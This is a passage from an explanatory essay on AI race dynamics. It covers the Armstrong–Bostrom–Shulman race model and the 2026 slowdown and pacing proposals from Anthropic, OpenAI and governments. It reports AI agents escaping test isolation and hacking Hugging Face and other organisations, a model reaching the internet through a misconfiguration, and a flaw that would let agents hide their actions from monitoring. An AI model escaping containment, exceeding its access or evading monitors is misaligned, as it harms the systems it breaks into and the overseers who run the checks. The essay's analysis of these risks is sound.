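Under the third assumption, the formula reaches infinity after about 2.2 years. No real process could do that, but the pace could still become extreme before other limits stopped it. After one year, a study as uncertain as METR's could not reliably distinguish 2.4 from 3.1. The difference would be obvious after two years, but under the third assumption Anthropic would by then have made almost nine years of progress.

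## Whether rival developers can slow down together

Developers may have to decide whether to slow down before anyone knows how strong the feedback loop is. A company that stops alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. If they all stop, none loses ground, but each has a reason to restart in secret. Researchers at Oxford described this problem in a short mathematical model in 2013, and several companies faced it in practice in 2026.

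### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of how careful the losing teams were.

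| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| Another team wins and that team's AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

A team with an enmity, e, of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a number µ. If µ is large, the teams differ so much in ability that cutting precautions rarely changes who wins, but if it is small, a little recklessness can decide the race.

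Suppose two teams are competing, with µ and e both equal to 1, and neither team knows how capable it is. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If Team A cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, it wins 59.5 per cent of the time and its AI works in nine-tenths of those cases, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. Team B's falls to about 0.41, which gives it a reason to cut its own precautions.

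The undercutting stops when both teams are at 0.5. If A went down to 0.4, it would again win 59.5 per cent of the time, but its payoff would be 0.238, less than the 0.25 it gets at 0.5. Neither team can gain by changing its choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is now 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had stayed careful. Such situations are called prisoner's dilemmas, a comparison that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI companies.

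The general solution comes from weighing a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the benefit is εse/µ. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The two are equal when

s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts.

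Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

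Knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in every case compared. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When all the capabilities are public, the size of the lead limits how cautious the leader can be. A leader ahead of the second team by Δ chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams. If it were any more cautious, the second team could profitably overtake it by taking risks. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2.

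Adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, µ is 6 and e is 0.5, the risk is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five teams than among two. For most other cases, Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage. Teams that trust one another could also agree to be more careful than they would be at the equilibrium.

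### What the model leaves out

The model has one race with one winner. Real companies release a new AI model every few months, so they can respond when a rival breaks an agreement, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The paper lists other simplifications, such as every team feeling the same enmity towards every other and all teams going straight to the equilibrium instead of adjusting step by step.

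In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader wanted to add a government regulator. Another thought that developers would have to make their systems safe in some respects for them to work in the real world at all. That is true of faults that customers notice, but less so of a system that behaves well until it has a chance to do something else.

Teams in the model also know exactly how safe they are, whereas a real developer that believes its safety level, s, is 0.9 may be at 0.5. Extra time does not make the teams safer either, because they choose s and research does not improve it. The model therefore shows why rivals neglect precautions they already have, but not the value of a joint delay if nobody yet knew which precautions were needed.

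The finding about information applies only to capabilities. If companies publish test scores, each can see how close its rivals are, which, according to the model, may make them less careful. But inspecting one another's precautions would let them check whether everyone was keeping an agreement. The current situation is close to the worst combination, because public benchmarks show roughly who is ahead, the leads are short, and outsiders can see very little of the safety work.

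### Appeals and promises

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Institute also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The signers included Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer stopped, and Musk launched his own AI company that year.

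Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks the request for a six-month pause made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about technical research, but governments and companies could have used the six months to work out how to inspect a training run, a question they still had not settled in 2026.

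Later in 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not adequate for them, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the model's result for public capabilities, in which the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead.

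In June, Anthropic argued that the world should at least have the option to slow or temporarily pause development. According to Fudan University's summary of the proposal, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. A pause would therefore have to cover well-resourced laboratories in several countries, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), replied that a company with billions of dollars coming in would find it convenient for its competitors to pause.

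Staff at the companies made a similar request on 28 July in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers, including Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Unlike the signers of the 2023 letter, they did not ask anybody to stop. OpenAI endorsed the letter in equally conditional terms, saying it expected that AI might "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world would have to pace it (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

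The request was modest, but it addressed the weakest part of the earlier appeals, which was verification. A company has much less reason to keep a promise to pause if it cannot tell whether its rivals are keeping theirs.

### The pauses of 2026

By the time the letter appeared, OpenAI had paused some of its training. In July a large group of its AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a test of hacking ability, got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios quotes Altman as saying this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Later incidents led to more pauses, though one pause was not a response to an incident.

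| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside tests of hacking ability, and some riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Claude models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests |
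| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models, and their use inside the company | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources into safety during the summer pause. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when all the drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. Siegler notes that the comparison fails in one respect, because the companies had made no formal agreement. A company that slowed down had no assurance that the others would not overtake it.

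OpenAI's pause began on 20 September, after a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted internet access and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down agents, then resumed training on 1 October.

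OpenAI made real repairs, but outsiders could not confirm that they were complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

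Anthropic's November delay affects *pretraining*, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The delay is mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people intend, according to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is due to begin in January. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by then, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continue during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time.

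One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was really a pause, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining a model and would have spent those weeks on the later stages anyway. Another thought a fake pause was unlikely after such a public statement, because an employee would probably expose it, but neither reader could check. Anthropic also made other sacrifices that are harder to explain as part of a normal development cycle. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them.

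### The September essay and the replies

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 11 September 2026) reported that Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new customers for its most expensive ChatGPT subscription because it was short of computing power.

Amodei published his essay the next day. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He used *pacing* to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they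 should halt training.

He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each company would give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, as bank regulators sometimes have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

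Anthropic committed only to the first step, which a company can take without falling far behind its rivals. The second step is difficult even for companies that want it, because an agreement between competitors to limit output can break competition law. Amodei therefore asked for government support.

The replies came quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk said that Amodei was right. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, though Meta had itself delayed a model over safety and security. In the race model, an endorsement that requires no sacrifice does not change anyone's best choice, and these endorsements did not prevent November's run of new flagship models.

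The evaluators have made some difference, since METR's report on Anthropic came from this kind of access. But thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators everything an employee can see, because both have intellectual property to protect. An agreement to limit speed would need inspectors to look at the research methods that companies most want to hide from one another.

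### Washington and Beijing

President Trump said of AI in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". But on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord might therefore help companies learn whether their rivals are careful, but it does not limit how fast any of them develops AI.

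A few days earlier, after Trump had met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to an ongoing dialogue on AI, with another exchange due by November. The channel is useful once something has gone wrong, since it could, for example, prevent one government from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack. It does not commit either country to slowing down, and neither would accept such a commitment without a way to count the other's chips and inspect its training runs.

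AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as influencing when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed within a jurisdiction. The group had earlier published a plan that put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but it now suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better. This would be faster, since one legislature can act without a treaty, but whether it is better depends on how much of its lead the United States would give up.

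### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, proposing five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, submit to independent testing, and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a model that was too dangerous. The law would limit how quickly a model could help build its successor, and bar companies from training or deploying models above certain thresholds without suitable safeguards.

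For the limit on self-improvement, he suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help improve later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model, it will use the model for safety and security work but not for research that makes AI more capable.

A fixed wait matters most when progress is fastest. Suppose one generation takes 120 days to build and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, because its predecessor helps build it.

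| Wait between generations | Time to build ten generations |
|---|---|
| None | 389 days |
| 14 days | 515 days |
| 75 days | 1,064 days |

Without a wait, even an endless series of generations would take only 400 days, as in the earlier case of shrinking doubling times. A 14-day wait would keep generations at least 14 days apart. These figures exaggerate the delay somewhat, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

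The wait works more like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor than the control rods Amodei compares it to, because it lengthens the time between generations but does not limit how much each one gains. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them "significant", so a regulator would need a good measure of capability.

OpenAI answered within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose a limit on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that the limit would rise over time. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold. The first test would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing. OpenAI worries that people might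 lose control of even a perfectly aligned system.

It wants to base the thresholds largely on *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss discussed earlier. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Like loss, perplexity falls smoothly as models grow but does not show what a model can do. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at tasks without lowering its perplexity. UA.News reports that Pachocki acknowledged another weakness, that laboratories calculate perplexity differently.

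Both companies now support thresholds, but they disagree about enforcement. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law, because he does not think anyone should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. OpenAI asks the industry to agree on standards but does not explain what would happen to a company that broke them. Yet OpenAI also gives a good reason for enforcement when it says that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether rivals apply similar standards.

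### The case against slowing down

#### Lost benefits

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. With any delay in such cures, people would die who could have been saved, and they have a reasonable complaint.

The strength of this argument depends on the length of the delay. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 7.1 million people die in six weeks. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, and a six-week pause delayed it by the full six weeks. The pause would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 0.09 percentage points. A delay of twenty years would be much harder to justify by the same reasoning. Amodei is asking for a year or two, and he thinks progress would still seem fast.

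#### Rivals abroad

If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose its lead and the world might be no safer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about 6 to 7 months behind. On that estimate, a six-week delay by every American company would use up about a fifth of the lead. If American progress continued at half speed and Chinese progress did not slow, the lead would last about a year.

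Chinese progress would probably slow, however, because Chinese developers would have less to copy as they caught up with the Americans. They gain a good deal from following closely behind. For example, they train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that others have already proved. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this advantage.

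The effect on the United States' lead over China also depends on the type of slowdown. Limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the lead, though, according to ChinaTalk, probably not eliminate it. If companies held finished models back for six months longer, Chinese developers would get new models to learn from about six months later, and the gap might stay the same or even widen. But delaying releases does not slow progress in the models that companies use internally, which are the ones that speed up research.

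These estimates support a slowdown of months better than one of many years. A long slowdown would need either China's agreement or very effective control over its supply of chips. Amodei asks for talks but also supports stricter export controls. The controls protect the lead that makes a pause possible, but they may also increase hostility and so make an agreement less likely.

#### Concentration of power

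In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A leading company benefits from any rule that keeps its rivals behind it. In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would suit it.

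A rich company can afford expensive tests and audits more easily than a new one can. Rules could also restrict models whose weights anyone may download, which some people value because they prevent a few companies from controlling AI. Anthropic says it has never advocated banning such models, although Amodei has called for a crackdown on rivals that copy models by training on their outputs.

This is a strong reason not to let the companies write or enforce the rules, but a weak reason to let them race. Karpf himself thinks that regulation shapes what companies find profitable, and that a few unrestrained companies racing for investors' money will produce the worst outcome. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, doubts that Anthropic's campaign is typical regulatory capture, which usually happens slowly and out of public view. Rules that apply only to the largest training runs would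 spare small companies. An unregulated race could also concentrate power if one company automated its research first and kept the results to itself.

#### Doubt that an explosion is near

Someone who agrees with Naam that the feedback loop is still weak may see little reason to slow down. Developers might pause repeatedly for an event that is decades away, and people would then stop taking the warnings seriously.

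The proposals would impose different burdens if he is right. A general pause would be a heavy burden whether or not an explosion was coming. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be a light one if new models took a year to build and contributed only modestly to the next ones. A threshold that no model reached would add almost nothing beyond the testing. Someone who doubts that an explosion is coming therefore has good reason to oppose stopping now, but little reason to oppose preparing rules that apply only if progress accelerates. Such doubts also don't resolve Amodei's worry about agents that break into other companies' computers, which agents have already done without an explosion.

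#### Critics who want more

Others think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed, with Senator Bernie Sanders, a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer took part.

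RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if somebody else does. Anthropic would then make a good outcome less likely by dropping out. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90 per cent whoever came first, everyone should prefer it. This position is consistent, but it is open to Shulman's warning about bias. If every leading company claimed that the chance was 80 per cent with itself in the lead and 60 per cent with a rival, each would support a joint slowdown but refuse to slow down first.

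### Pauses after accidents and checks planned in advance

Three of the four pauses in 2026 followed an incident. Omohundro, Armstrong and, in 2001, Yudkowsky wanted checks whether or not anything had gone wrong, because they feared that the first serious failure might be irreversible. The companies were fortunate that their agents could cause alarm but not lasting damage.

The conditions for continuing also differed. In Omohundro's plan, people build the next system only after proving that it will stay within its limits. OpenAI resumed in October after it had found and closed several ways out of its test environments. This provided evidence about how secure the environments were, but little about why a model would try to escape them. Nobody knows how long it would take to correct a model's goals, but a developer can repair a network setting in days, so a pause that lasts only until such repairs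 are made will usually be short.

Anthropic's November delay is closer to a planned check, since no incident caused it and the company says it will extend the delay if its security is not good enough. But Anthropic chose the date, sets the standard and judges its own compliance. The six-week delay is also slightly shorter than a leading model's usual lead over its rivals.

The 14-day wait most closely resembles controlled ascent because it applies to every new frontier model. Yudkowsky's program would have stopped until its programmers returned and approved its changes, however long that took. Anthropic's wait, however, ends after 14 days unless someone extends it, even if its researchers do not yet understand the model. OpenAI's thresholds, which are still only a proposal, would have no time limit because a developer could not pass one until it had demonstrated its safeguards.
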